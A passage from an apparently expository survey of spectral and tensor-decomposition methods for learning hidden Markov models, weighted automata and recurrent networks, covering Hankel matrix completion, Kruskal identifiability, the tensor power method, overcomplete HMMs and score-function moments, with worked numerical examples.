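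A learner can count prefixes or substrings instead of whole strings. Balle and colleagues consider the probability that a string begins with $x$ and the expected number of times that $x$ occurs in a string. Under a mild condition, weighted automata with the same matrices $A_\sigma$ compute both functions, and only the start and end vectors differ. If $A$ is the sum of the matrices $A_\sigma$, replacing $\beta$ by $(I-A)^{-1}\beta$ adds up the probabilities of all possible continuations, and also replacing $\alpha^\top$ by $\alpha^\top(I-A)^{-1}$ adds up everything that could come before. The condition ensures that these sums converge. A learner can therefore fit an automaton to substring counts, which use every position of every string, and convert it into one for whole strings.

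Several finite-sample bounds cover this setting, and Balle and colleagues review them without proving new ones. The proofs follow the same pattern as the one for HMMs. In the form that Balle and Mohri give, a sample of size polynomial in $n$, $m$, the numbers of prefixes and suffixes, $1/\sigma_m(H)$, the length $t$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$ is enough for

$$\sum_{|x|\le t}\big|f(x)-\hat f(x)\big|\le\varepsilon$$

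with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner must know $m$ and have a block of full rank.

Balle and Mohri state this for every weighted automaton that computes a probability distribution. The earlier review lists such a bound on the total error only for automata whose weights are themselves probabilities. For the general case, it lists a 2009 result by Bailly and others that bounds the error on each single string. This is a weaker guarantee because many small errors can add up to a large one. Bailly later bounded the total error over strings of all lengths, but for quadratic weighted automata, which square the output of an ordinary weighted automaton and so never return a negative value.

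These results are consistent with the hardness of noisy parity, because $\sigma_m(H)$ shrinks exponentially with the number of bits. For the parity HMM from earlier, with $d$ bits and 10% of the labels flipped, we can build the block by cutting the strings at a point with relevant bits on both sides and using all possible beginnings as prefixes and all possible remainders as suffixes. Every entry of the block is then $0.9\times2^{-d}$ or $0.1\times2^{-d}$, and the singular value that carries the parity is about $0.57\times2^{-d/2}$. For 100 bits this is $5\times10^{-16}$, which is below the sampling error until the sample reaches about $4\times10^{30}$ strings.

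### When entries are missing

Often the values of $f$ are not probabilities, and the learner cannot choose which ones to see. The data might be DNA sequences labelled with laboratory measurements, or records of an agent's behaviour labelled with rewards. Balle and Mohri (2012), in *Spectral Learning of General Weighted Automata via Constrained Matrix Completion*, treat this as regression over strings. The learner receives strings with real-valued labels, drawn from an unknown distribution, and has to predict the labels of new strings. The sample leaves most cells of any large block empty.

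Two constraints help to fill the gaps. All cells with the same joined string must have the same value, and the completed block should have low rank. Suppose the value $y$ of *aaaa*, in the bottom right cell of the corner of the counting table, is missing. The determinant is $4-y$, so only $y=4$ gives rank 2. But low rank does not always determine a missing value uniquely. If the value $y$ of *aa* is missing instead, it appears in three cells, and the rank is 2 for $y=2$, $y\approx0.73$ and $y\approx-2.73$.

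Minimising the rank directly is also computationally difficult. Balle and Mohri point out that even finding the smallest weighted automaton consistent with a labelled sample is hard. Their method replaces the rank by the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Among all blocks with the Hankel structure, it picks the one that minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell\big(H(w_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\|H\|_*,$$

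where $(w_i,y_i)$ are the labelled strings that fit in the block, $\ell$ is a convex loss such as the squared error, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem is convex, so it has no local minima worse than the global one. The usual spectral steps then turn the completed block into an automaton.

However, the nuclear norm is only a substitute for rank, and it favours small entries. In the example with *aaaa* missing, minimising the nuclear norm while holding the other cells fixed gives *aaaa* a value of about 2.4 instead of 4.

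Balle and Mohri's guarantee is accordingly about prediction error and not about recovering $f$. Suppose the labels lie between $-M$ and $M$, and consider all weighted automata whose full Hankel matrix has nuclear norm at most $R$, with outputs clipped to the same range. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such function $g$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,|g(w)-y|\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N|g(w_i)-y_i|+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}+O\!\left(\frac{R\big(\log(N+1)+\sqrt{W\log(N+1)}\big)}{N}\right).$$

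$W$ is the smallest count, over all ways of splitting each sample string in two, of how often the most common beginning or ending appears. With 10,000 strings, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the middle term is about 0.04.

The bound does not assume that an automaton produced the labels, so it covers the agnostic setting. But it only limits how much larger the error can be on new strings than on the sample, and the error on the sample may itself be large. It also excludes functions whose values grow or persist on long strings, such as the counting function, whose Hankel matrix has an infinite nuclear norm.

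### Linear second-order networks are weighted automata

*Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Rabusseau, Li and Precup, 2019) proved that on one-hot inputs, second-order networks without activation functions compute exactly the functions that weighted automata compute, with one hidden unit per state. A one-hot input, with a 1 in the position of symbol $\sigma$ and 0 elsewhere, selects one slice of the network's weight table $\mathcal A$. Let $A_\sigma$ be the transpose of that slice. Then $h_t=A_{x_t}^\top h_{t-1}$, and if $h_0=\alpha$, the hidden vector after $k$ symbols is $(A_{x_1}\cdots A_{x_k})^\top\alpha$. The inner product of this vector with the end vector $\beta$ is the automaton's value. If the output has several coordinates, the network has one end vector for each.

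On symbol sequences, the spectral algorithm for weighted automata is therefore also an algorithm for training these networks. But a network also accepts inputs that are not one-hot. If the counting automaton, written as a network, receives the vector $(0.5,0.5)$ twice, it returns 1, the average number of *a*'s in *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*. In general the output is a weighted sum of the values on symbol strings:

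$$f(x_1,\dots,x_l)=\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_l}[x_1]_{i_1}\cdots[x_l]_{i_l}\;\mathcal H^{(l)}_{i_1\cdots i_l},$$

where the table $\mathcal H^{(l)}$ holds the network's values on all one-hot sequences of length $l$. These values determine the network's behaviour on all real-valued inputs.

### Learning from real-valued inputs

With real-valued data, the learner may never see a one-hot sequence, so it cannot read off the entries of $\mathcal H^{(l)}$. But each example gives one linear equation in those entries, whose coefficients are products of input coordinates. Rabusseau and colleagues recover $\mathcal H^{(l)}$ from these equations by linear regression, then use it to fill Hankel blocks and apply the spectral steps.

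The simplest version takes all one-hot sequences of length $L$ as both prefixes and suffixes. It needs the tables for lengths $L$, $2L$ and $2L+1$, which supply the vectors $h_P$ and $h_S$, the block $H$ and the blocks $H_\sigma$. For inputs of dimension $d$, the table for length $l$ has $d^l$ entries per output coordinate. Rabusseau and colleagues proved that the algorithm recovers the function exactly, with probability one, if:

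- a linear second-order network with $m$ units, and no fewer, computes the function;
- the block for length $L$ has rank $m$;
- the input coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution;
- the outputs contain no noise;
- there are at least $d^l$ examples for each of the three lengths.

The proof has to show that the regression has a unique solution, which is true unless a certain determinant is zero. That determinant is a polynomial in the inputs and is not identically zero, so for random real-valued inputs it is nonzero with probability one. For the counting network, $L=1$ is enough, and $2+4+8=14$ examples determine the network.

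The required number of examples depends strongly on $L$. Li and colleagues proved that if the network's parameters are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, any $L$ with $d^L\ge m$ works. The smallest such $L$ requires fewer than $d^3m^2$ examples of the longest length, which is polynomial in $d$ and $m$.

Specially built networks can require much longer sequences. For example, the function that equals 1 on the string *aa* and 0 on all others has rank 3, but its block for $L=1$ has rank 1 and its block for every other $L$ is zero. The learner therefore has to combine strings of different lengths, for example by padding short ones with an extra symbol that leaves the value unchanged. If the string has nine *a*'s instead of two, the rank is 10 and the learner needs sequences of up to 19 inputs. At that length the regression has $2^{19}$ unknowns for $d=2$ and $10^{19}$ for $d=10$.

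Real-valued inputs can also make large alphabets manageable. With 10,000 words and $L=1$, one-hot inputs give $10^{12}$ unknowns. Representing each word as a vector of 50 numbers instead, as Rabusseau and colleagues suggest, reduces this to 125,000. The target function must then be linear in those vectors, a much stronger assumption than linearity in one-hot inputs.

### Using the tensor-train structure

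Plain regression treats the $d^l$ entries as unrelated, but each of them is a product of the same few matrices:

$$\mathcal H^{(l)}_{i_1\cdots i_l}=\alpha^\top A_{i_1}\cdots A_{i_l}\beta.$$

A table of this form has a tensor-train decomposition of rank at most $m$, meaning that a chain of small tables, one per position, determines all its entries. For $d=10$, $l=5$ and $m=5$, the full table has 100,000 entries and the chain has 850. This is stronger than low matrix rank, because it implies that the table has low rank wherever one cuts the sequence in two.

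A learner can exploit this structure by alternating two steps. It moves the estimated table a little in the direction that reduces the regression error, then replaces it with a nearby table of low tensor-train rank. Finding the nearest such table is NP-hard, but a series of singular value decompositions finds one that is almost as close. Li and colleagues also fit the small tables directly, without building the full one.

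The structure also speeds up the later steps. For $n$ symbols, $m$ states, and all strings of length $L$ as prefixes and suffixes, the ordinary computation takes on the order of $mn^{2L}+m^2n^{L+1}$ operations. If the tables are already available as chains, it takes on the order of $m^3Ln$ operations. With ten symbols, five states and $L=5$, this reduces the number of operations from roughly 50 billion to roughly 6,000.

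In simulations by Rabusseau and colleagues, the methods that use low rank needed fewer examples, but the exact-recovery theorem covers only plain regression with noiseless outputs. If the noise is independent and averages to zero, regression still converges to the true tables, so the estimated network should converge too. But this argument does not establish how many examples are needed, and in 2020 Li and colleagues left the analysis of noise to future work.

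Such an analysis would have to account for how errors grow over long sequences. The structure of an HMM's matrices keeps errors from growing exponentially, but a general linear network lacks that structure. If an eigenvalue that should be 1 is estimated as 1.01, the corresponding part of the hidden vector is 2.7 times too large after 100 steps.

### What the network loses without activation functions

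Feed-forward linear networks are easy to learn because training them amounts to linear regression. Linear second-order recurrent networks are harder to learn because they multiply inputs from different times, but this also lets them compute more functions. They can represent every finite automaton and every HMM. Nonlinear recurrent networks can represent far more functions, including every computable function if the arithmetic has unlimited precision.

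On symbol sequences, a linear second-order network can compute only functions whose Hankel matrix has finite rank. Two linear units can compute the number of *a*'s minus the number of *b*'s. But no linear network of any size can output 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 otherwise, because the rows *a*, *aa*, *aaa*, ... and columns *b*, *bb*, *bbb*, ... of that function's Hankel matrix again form an infinite identity matrix, which has infinite rank. Applying a single nonlinear function to the output of the two-unit network would be enough to compute it.

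The restriction is more severe on real-valued inputs. The output is linear in each input vector separately, so doubling one vector doubles the output. Adding a constant entry to the inputs allows an offset but no curvature. On sequences of length one, the network is therefore a linear regression, and it cannot compute the square or the absolute value of its input, however many hidden units it has. On longer sequences it can multiply inputs from different times, but not an input by itself.

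## Recovering the hidden parameters by tensor decomposition

A forecaster can work with operators in an unknown basis, but anyone who wants to interpret the hidden states needs $T$ and $O$ themselves. Pham and colleagues give the example of disease progression, where the states are stages of a disease, $T$ contains the rates at which patients move between stages, and $O$ shows which symptoms belong to each stage. In evolutionary biology, the transition matrices describe how DNA mutates along a line of descent. The operators $B_x$ of Hsu and colleagues can't be interpreted this way, because the unknown change of basis mixes the states.

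### Why pairs of symbols are not enough

Let $D=T\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)$, so that $D_{kl}$ is the probability that the first state is $l$ and the second is $k$. The pair table is then $P_{21}=ODO^\top$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$ODO^\top=(OQ)\,(Q^{-1}D\,Q^{-\top})\,(OQ)^\top,$$

so $OQ$ fits the pair frequencies as well as $O$ does. If the columns of $Q$ sum to 1 and the new matrices have no negative entries, they define another valid HMM.

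For the worked example with $T=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix}$, $O=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.2\\0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}$ and $\pi=(0.6,0.4)$, taking $Q=O^{-1}$ gives one such rival. Its observation matrix is the identity, so each symbol reveals its state and nothing is hidden. Its transition matrix is $\begin{pmatrix}0.715&0.465\\0.285&0.535\end{pmatrix}$ and its initial distribution is $(0.62,0.38)$. The two models have exactly the same pair frequencies but different triple frequencies. The probability of 1,1,1 is 0.325 in the original and 0.317 in the rival. Mattfeld credits Chang (1996) with proving that pairs do not determine the parameters of such models, and with a method that recovers them from triples.

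### Three views of one hidden state

The second hidden state separates the past from the future. Given that state, the symbols $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are independent, so they act as three separate measurements, or views, of it. Their joint table is therefore a sum over the $m$ values of the middle state:

$$\Pr[x_1=i,\,x_2=j,\,x_3=k]=\sum_{h=1}^m w_h\,F_{ih}\,O_{jh}\,G_{kh}.$$

Here $w=T\pi$ is the distribution of the middle state, $G=OT$ gives the next symbol's distribution for each middle state, and $F=O\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,T^\top\mathrm{diag}(w)^{-1}$ gives the previous symbol's. Each term is the product of three vectors and a number, which makes it a rank-one table. In the example, $F$ and $G$ happen to be equal, and the two terms are

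$$0.6\begin{pmatrix}0.76\\0.24\end{pmatrix}\!\otimes\!\begin{pmatrix}0.9\\0.1\end{pmatrix}\!\otimes\!\begin{pmatrix}0.76\\0.24\end{pmatrix}+0.4\begin{pmatrix}0.41\\0.59\end{pmatrix}\!\otimes\!\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\!\otimes\!\begin{pmatrix}0.41\\0.59\end{pmatrix}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that each cell of the table is a product of one entry from each vector. The cell for 1,1,1 is $0.6\times0.76\times0.9\times0.76+0.4\times0.41\times0.2\times0.41=0.325$.

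A matrix has many decompositions into rank-one terms, as the rival model showed, but a three-way table often has only one. Kruskal gave a sufficient condition for this in 1977. The Kruskal rank $k_M$ of a matrix $M$ is the largest $r$ for which every set of $r$ columns is linearly independent. If

$$k_F+k_O+k_G\ge 2m+2,$$

the decomposition into $m$ terms is unique, apart from the order of the terms and the scaling of the vectors within each term. The columns of $F$, $O$ and $G$ sum to 1, which fixes the scaling. The order remains free, so the data determine the parameters only up to relabelling the states.

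When $F$ and $G$ both have rank $m$, Kruskal's condition requires only $k_O\ge2$, which means that no two states have the same output distribution. Kruskal's proof provides no algorithm, but *Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014) describes one for this case that finds polynomial roots and solves linear equations. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) uses Kruskal ranks to derive conditions under which a particular HMM is identifiable, rather than a guarantee for almost all HMMs.

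The condition fails in the earlier example of four states that emit uniformly from $\{1,2\}$, $\{3,4\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. There $k_O=3$, and $F$ and $G$ cannot have a higher rank than $O$, so the sum is at most 9, one short of the required 10. If the learner uses two symbols on each side of the middle one, the outer ranks rise to 4 for almost every $T$, and the sum is 11.

### Reading the parameters from eigenvalues

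If $T$ and $O$ have full rank, an eigenvalue calculation is enough. Let $P_{31}$ be the table of first and third symbols, which is the sum of the tables $P_{3x1}$ over all middle symbols $x$. Then

$$P_{3x1}=(OT)\,\mathrm{diag}(O_{x,1},\dots,O_{x,m})\,T\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,O^\top,\qquad P_{31}=(OT)\,T\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,O^\top.$$

With as many symbols as states, multiplying the first by the inverse of the second cancels the shared factors on the right:

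$$P_{3x1}P_{31}^{-1}=(OT)\,\mathrm{diag}(O_{x,1},\dots,O_{x,m})\,(OT)^{-1}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the probabilities with which the states emit $x$, and its eigenvectors are the columns of $OT$. With more symbols than states, the learner first projects the tables with the matrix $U$ from the prediction algorithm. In the example,

$$P_{31}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4138&0.2062\\0.2062&0.1738\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_{311}P_{31}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.0968&-0.6232\\0.2832&0.0032\end{pmatrix}.$$

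The eigenvalues sum to 1.1 and multiply to 0.18, so they are 0.9 and 0.2, the first row of $O$. Each column of $O$ sums to 1, so the second row is $(0.1,0.8)$. The eigenvectors, scaled so that their entries sum to 1, are $(0.76,0.24)$ and $(0.41,0.59)$. Multiplying them by $O^{-1}$ gives the columns $(0.8,0.2)$ and $(0.3,0.7)$ of $T$, and $O^{-1}P_1$ gives $\pi=(0.6,0.4)$.

The prediction algorithm divides by $P_{21}$ instead of $P_{31}$. The resulting matrix $B_1$ has eigenvalues of about 0.74 and 0.12, which combine emission and transition probabilities. Dividing by $P_{31}$ separates emission from transition probabilities but makes the calculation more sensitive to noise, because the first and third symbols are two transitions apart. The smallest singular value of $P_{31}$ is 0.055, half that of $P_{21}$.

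Suppose the learner overestimates the probability of 1,1,1 by 0.001 and underestimates that of 1,2,1 by the same amount, so that $P_{31}$ stays exact. The eigenvalues become 0.905 and 0.201. If the states emit symbol 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 instead, the same error gives eigenvalues of 0.88 and 0.55.

### Mossel and Roch's algorithm

Two states can also emit a symbol with the same probability. The eigenvalue for that symbol is then repeated, and any nonzero linear combination of the two states' eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. Switching to another symbol may not help, because a different pair of states may tie on it. Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, therefore combine all the symbols, drawing a random weight $g_x$ from a normal distribution for each one and decomposing $\sum_x g_xP_{3x1}P_{31}^{-1}$. The eigenvalue for state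 $i$ is then $\sum_x g_xO_{xi}$, so two states with different output distributions have different eigenvalues with probability 1.

However, the eigenvalues may be close. The gap between those of states $i$ and $j$ is normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the distance between their columns of $O$. It falls below a fraction $\delta$ of that distance with probability about $0.8\delta$. Even with only two states, succeeding 99% of the time requires estimates accurate enough to separate eigenvalues whose gap is about 1/80 of the distance. This is why the data required grows polynomially with the inverse of the permitted failure probability. Hsu and colleagues consider these small gaps the main source of instability in this method.

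Mossel and Roch proved that the approach nevertheless takes polynomial time. They allow the HMM to have a different transition matrix at every step. For strings of length $t$, they require every matrix to have a determinant of absolute value at least $t^{-c}$, for some constant $c$, and every state to have at least inverse-polynomial probability at each step. Their algorithm returns an HMM whose distribution over strings is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one in total variation distance.

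The determinant condition is close to the weakest possible if noisy parity is hard. When the matrices can change from step to step, four states are enough to generate noisy parities, and every matrix in that construction has determinant 0. Mossel and Roch mix a small multiple of the identity, $t^{-a}I$, into each matrix. A learner with far fewer than $t^{a-1}$ samples cannot distinguish the resulting model from the original. An efficient algorithm that worked for determinants smaller than every inverse polynomial would therefore solve noisy parity.

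### The tensor power method

Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models*, remove the dependence on eigenvalue gaps by decomposing the three-way table directly. Their method first transforms the table so that all three views have the same vectors. If the learner encodes symbols as one-hot vectors and uses the middle symbol as the reference, it multiplies $x_1$ by $P_{23}P_{13}^{-1}=OF^{-1}$, where $P_{23}$ and $P_{13}$ are tables of pairs. A similar multiplication transforms $x_3$. The averages of products then become

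$$M_2=\sum_i w_i\,O_i\otimes O_i,\qquad M_3=\sum_i w_i\,O_i\otimes O_i\otimes O_i,$$

where $O_i$ is column $i$ of $O$. These are the pair and triple frequencies that would arise if one hidden state emitted all the symbols.

The next step, whitening, makes the vectors perpendicular. The learner finds a matrix $W$ for which $W^\top M_2W=I$, using the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $M_2$. The vectors $v_i=\sqrt{w_i}\,W^\top O_i$ then satisfy $\sum_i v_iv_i^\top=I$. Since there are $m$ of them in $m$ dimensions, they must be perpendicular and have length 1. Applying $W$ to all three sides of $M_3$ gives

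$$\widetilde M_3=\sum_i\lambda_i\,v_i\otimes v_i\otimes v_i,\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{w_i}}.$$

The power method starts from a random vector $\theta$ of length 1 and repeatedly replaces it with

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i^\top\theta)^2\,v_i,$$

rescaled to length 1. Each round squares the components of $\theta$, so the leading one soon dominates. If $\lambda_2v_2^\top\theta$ starts at 0.6 times $\lambda_1v_1^\top\theta$, the ratio after each of the next four rounds is 0.36, 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003. The learner then subtracts the component it has found and repeats the procedure for the others. It recovers $w_i=1/\lambda_i^2$ and $O_i=\lambda_i(W^\top)^+v_i$, and obtains $\pi$ and $T$ from the single and pair frequencies.

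The tensor power method works even when eigenvalues are equal. If $\lambda_1=\lambda_2$ in a matrix, every nonzero combination of the two eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so the matrix doesn't determine $v_1$ and $v_2$. With a tensor, each iteration squares the coefficients, up to scaling. Coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6 become proportional to 0.64 and 0.36, and the iteration converges to $v_1$. The tensor method can also reach any $v_i$ from a suitable starting vector, whereas the matrix power method finds only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

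With estimated moments, the table usually has no exact decomposition into perpendicular vectors, so Anandkumar and colleagues proved a perturbation bound. Suppose the whitened table has error at most $\varepsilon$, measured as the largest value that the error can produce in any one direction, and $\varepsilon\le C\min_i\lambda_i/m$ for a certain constant $C$. With enough random restarts, a number polynomial in $m$ and close to linear for large $m$, the method returns estimates that satisfy

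$$\|\hat v_i-v_i\|\le\frac{8\varepsilon}{\lambda_i},\qquad |\hat\lambda_i-\lambda_i|\le5\varepsilon$$

for every $i$, after a suitable relabelling, with any chosen probability below 1. The bound contains no eigenvalue gap, and the errors from successive subtractions do not pile up. Since $\lambda_i\ge1$ for an HMM, every direction is accurate to within $8\varepsilon$.

But the theorem starts from the whitened table, and whitening magnifies sampling errors. According to *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020), an error in the original three-way table grows by a factor of about $\sigma^{-3/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $M_2$. This factor is 10 in the worked example and about 3,000 when the output probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. Nearly identical states therefore remain a problem for the power method, even though it solves the problem of close eigenvalues.

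*Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* also notes that alternating least squares often performs better in practice. This method holds two sets of vectors fixed, fits the third by linear regression, and rotates through the three sets.

### More hidden states than symbols

An HMM that produces text one character at a time has few symbols but may need many hidden states. Such an HMM is called overcomplete. As in the prediction algorithm, the learner can use longer windows, here of $2\tau+1$ symbols. The $\tau$ symbols before the middle one form the first view, and the $\tau$ symbols after it form the third. Each of these two views has $n^\tau$ possible values, so it can have rank $m$ once $n^\tau\ge m$.

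Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, used this grouping and Kruskal's theorem to prove that almost all HMMs are identifiable. Their condition on the window is $\binom{\tau+n-1}{n-1}\ge m$. With an alphabet of two symbols and 100 states, this requires windows of 199 symbols, and the table has about $8\times10^{59}$ cells. Huang and others later reduced the length to a multiple of $\log_n m$. Sharan, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Overcomplete HMMs*, proved that $2\lceil\log_n m\rceil+1$ symbols are enough for almost all HMMs, which in this example means windows of 15 symbols and a table of 32,768 cells.

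These results assume exact probabilities, and the exceptions can include models of practical interest, such as those with sparse transitions. Sharan and colleagues therefore asked which structured HMMs a learner can recover from a polynomial number of samples. They assume that:

- $T$ and the transition matrix of the time-reversed chain are well-conditioned, so that different starting distributions remain distinguishable for a while;
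- the chain almost always visits at least $10\log_n m$ different states within $15\log_n m$ steps, which rules out short cycles;
- each state moves almost always to one of a few successors;
- each state emits almost always one of a few symbols, chosen at random.

Under these conditions, and for most random choices of $O$, windows with $\tau=15\log_n m$ and a number of samples polynomial in $m$ and $1/\varepsilon$ are enough to estimate the parameters to within $\varepsilon$. Like Mossel and Roch's algorithm, this one uses eigenvalues of random combinations of slices.

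A large cycle of states shows why random outputs help. Suppose 1,000 states follow one another in a fixed order, and each always emits the same symbol, a 0 or a 1 chosen by coin toss when the model was built. There are about 500,000 pairs of starting states, and the chance that a given pair produces the same 30 symbols is about one in a billion. So the next 30 symbols are almost certainly enough to identify the starting state.

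When transitions are random, the proof compares two groups of starting states. If both groups produced nearly the same outputs, most of their paths would have to meet, because with high probability paths that never meet produce different strings. But if most paths met, the two groups would soon have nearly the same distribution over states, which the first assumption rules out.

If the hidden state never changes, the order of the symbols carries no information. With two symbols, only the number of 1s matters, so the learner needs windows whose length is proportional to $m$. Short cycles cause a milder version of the problem. In simulations with 128 states, Sharan and colleagues found that the calculation became less stable as cycles grew shorter or states had more successors.

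The theorem covers far less than the simulations might suggest. With the constants used in the proof, a state may have at most $n^{1/16}$ likely successors, so it can have two only if the alphabet has at least 65,536 symbols. The table for the required window has $n\,m^{30}$ cells. Sharan and colleagues say that other constants are possible and that their assumptions are probably stronger than necessary.

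Sharan and colleagues expected that the outputs need not be fully random. *Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* (2018) gives a polynomial-time guarantee of this kind for an observation matrix chosen by an adversary and then perturbed by small random noise. The observations must have at least $m^\eta$ dimensions, for a constant $\eta>0$. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) shows that the HMMs covered by Sharan and colleagues also satisfy the conditions of an algorithm that can request continuations of chosen histories.

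### Overcomplete models that data cannot pin down

Sharan and colleagues also proved a negative result that holds regardless of computing time. Suppose the hidden state moves to a random neighbour on a graph where every state has $d=m^\epsilon$ neighbours, for some constant $\epsilon>0$. Suppose also that the alphabet is very small compared with $m$ and the output distributions are random. Then, for most choices of these distributions, no learner can recover the transitions even approximately from polynomially many samples, whatever polynomial window length it uses.

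The proof compares the number of bits needed to specify the graph, which is on the order of $md$ or more, with the number contained in the measured string frequencies. There are at most $m$ strings of length $\lfloor\log_n m\rfloor$, so their frequencies contain only about $m$ bits, up to logarithmic factors. Longer strings add almost no information, because the influence of past states fades very quickly and each symbol carries little information about the state. For example, with a million states and a thousand neighbours each, the graph takes about 5 billion bits to specify, but the short strings have at most a million frequencies.

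In noisy parity, by contrast, the data contain enough information and only the computation is hard. The dense model's next symbol is easy to predict even though its transitions cannot feasibly be recovered. The proof shows that the last $\log_n m$ symbols determine the next symbol's distribution almost exactly, so a table of short-string frequencies predicts it well. Sharan and colleagues left open whether the obstacle is the large number of neighbours itself or only the poor conditioning of $T$ that accompanies it. They proposed testing this on a large cycle with a little dense random movement added.

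### Estimation near degenerate parameters

Nearly identical states limit the accuracy of every estimator, with or without tensors. Pham and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Abraham and others for HMMs with two states and a finite alphabet. It gives matching upper and lower bounds on the error as the two output distributions approach each other. In 2025 the same group proved bounds for more general outputs. These bounds also depend on how close the observations are to independent draws.

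Independence matters because, if the hidden state had no memory, the three views would determine only the overall symbol frequencies, which many choices of $O$ and $\pi$ fit equally well.

Pham and colleagues' bound for Gaussian outputs, described earlier, covers more than two states. To keep the same accuracy when the smallest distance between output centres is halved, the bound requires 16 times as many sequences if the centres form pairs, and 4,096 times as many if four lie in a single clump. The bound for the probabilities of hidden state sequences has an additional factor of $1/\Delta$, but the exponent does not grow with the number of time steps considered.

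If the fitted distribution of observations is accurate enough, each fitted centre matches one true centre, and the theory also bounds the errors in the individual transition probabilities. If the fitted model has surplus states, the guarantee covers only the combined probabilities of the fitted states that correspond to the same true state. These bounds assume that the global maximum of the likelihood has been found, and a tensor estimate can serve as a starting point for that search.

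## Learning a nonlinear recurrent network from moments

In an HMM or a weighted automaton, the moments are products of matrices, and linear algebra can take the products apart. A recurrent network with activation functions applies a nonlinear function at every step, so an ordinary average of inputs and outputs mixes the effects of many time steps. Sedghi and Anandkumar (2016), in *Training Input-Output Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Methods*, avoid much of this mixing by measuring derivatives. They study first-order networks of the form

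$$h_t=\mathrm{poly}_l(A_1x_t+Uh_{t-1}),\qquad \mathbb E[y_t\mid h_t]=A_2^\top h_t,$$

where $\mathrm{poly}_l$ applies a polynomial of degree $l$ to each entry. The network has $m$ hidden units, $d$ inputs and $q$ outputs. Row $i$ of $A_1$ holds the weights from the input to unit $i$, row $i$ of $U$ the weights from the previous state to unit $i$, and row $i$ of $A_2$ the weights from unit $i$ to the outputs. The learner sees an input $x_t$ and an output $y_t$ at every step, as when someone labels each frame of a video, but never sees $h_t$. Sedghi and Anandkumar call their algorithm GLOREE.

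### Turning averages into derivatives

The derivatives of the output with respect to the input contain the weights. A learner cannot differentiate an unknown network, but if it knows the probability density $p$ of the inputs, it can get the average derivative from an average over the data. Take a single real input $x$, let $G(x)=\mathbb E[y\mid x]$, and define $S_1(x)=-p'(x)/p(x)$. Integration by parts gives

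$$\mathbb E[y\,S_1(x)]=-\int G(x)\,p'(x)\,dx=-\big[G(x)\,p(x)\big]+\int G'(x)\,p(x)\,dx=\mathbb E[G'(x)].$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the values of $Gp$ at the two ends of the input range, and it has to be zero. Doing this $k$ times gives

$$\mathbb E[y\,S_k(x)]=\mathbb E[G^{(k)}(x)],\qquad S_k(x)=(-1)^k\,\frac{p^{(k)}(x)}{p(x)},$$

as long as the boundary terms vanish each time. $S_k$ is the score function of order $k$. For a standard Gaussian input, $S_1=x$, $S_2=x^2-1$ and $S_4=x^4-6x^2+3$, which are Hermite polynomials. If $G(x)=x^2$, for example, the average of $x^2(x^2-1)$ is $3-1=2$, the second derivative of $x^2$. When $x$ is a vector, $S_k$ is a table with $k$ indices, one entry for each partial derivative of order $k$.

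Charles Stein published the first-order identity for Gaussian inputs in 1972. Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2014), in *Score Function Features for Discriminative Learning*, extended it to every order for general smooth densities. The same three researchers then used it to train feedforward networks with one hidden layer, in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* (2015). If $G(x)=\sum_i c_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x)$, the third-order moment is

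$$\mathbb E[y\,S_3(x)]=\sum_i c_i\,\mathbb E[\sigma'''(w_i^\top x)]\;w_i\otimes w_i\otimes w_i,$$

and tensor decomposition recovers the directions $w_i$. The activation $\sigma$ affects only the coefficients, so the method works for sigmoids (smooth S-shaped functions) if none of the coefficients is zero. A Fourier method then finds the offsets inside the activations, and linear regression finds the output weights. For standard Gaussian inputs, the leading term of the sample bound grows as $m\,d^3 s_{\max}^2/(\varepsilon^2 s_{\min}^6)$, where $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values of the weight matrix. Doubling the number of inputs multiplies it by 8, and halving only $s_{\min}$ multiplies it by 64.

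In a sequence, the inputs may depend on one another. Sedghi and Anandkumar therefore differentiate the joint density of the whole sequence, but only with respect to $x_t$. If the inputs form a Markov chain, most factors of the density cancel, and the score depends only on $x_t$ and its two neighbours. In the June 2016 version of the paper, Sedghi and Anandkumar work this out for inputs that follow $x_t=\phi x_{t-1}+\text{noise}$, with standard Gaussian noise:

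$$S_1(t)=(1+\phi^2)\,x_t-\phi\,(x_{t-1}+x_{t+1}).$$

The neighbours of $x_t$ enter with a minus sign because they are correlated with $x_t$, and part of the correlation between $x_t$ and $y_t$ is due to $x_{t-1}$.

### The steps for a quadratic activation

Suppose the activation is the square. Write $a_j$, $u_j$ and $c_j$ for the rows of $A_1$, $U$ and $A_2$. The expected output is

$$\sum_j c_j\,(a_j^\top x_t+u_j^\top h_{t-1})^2.$$

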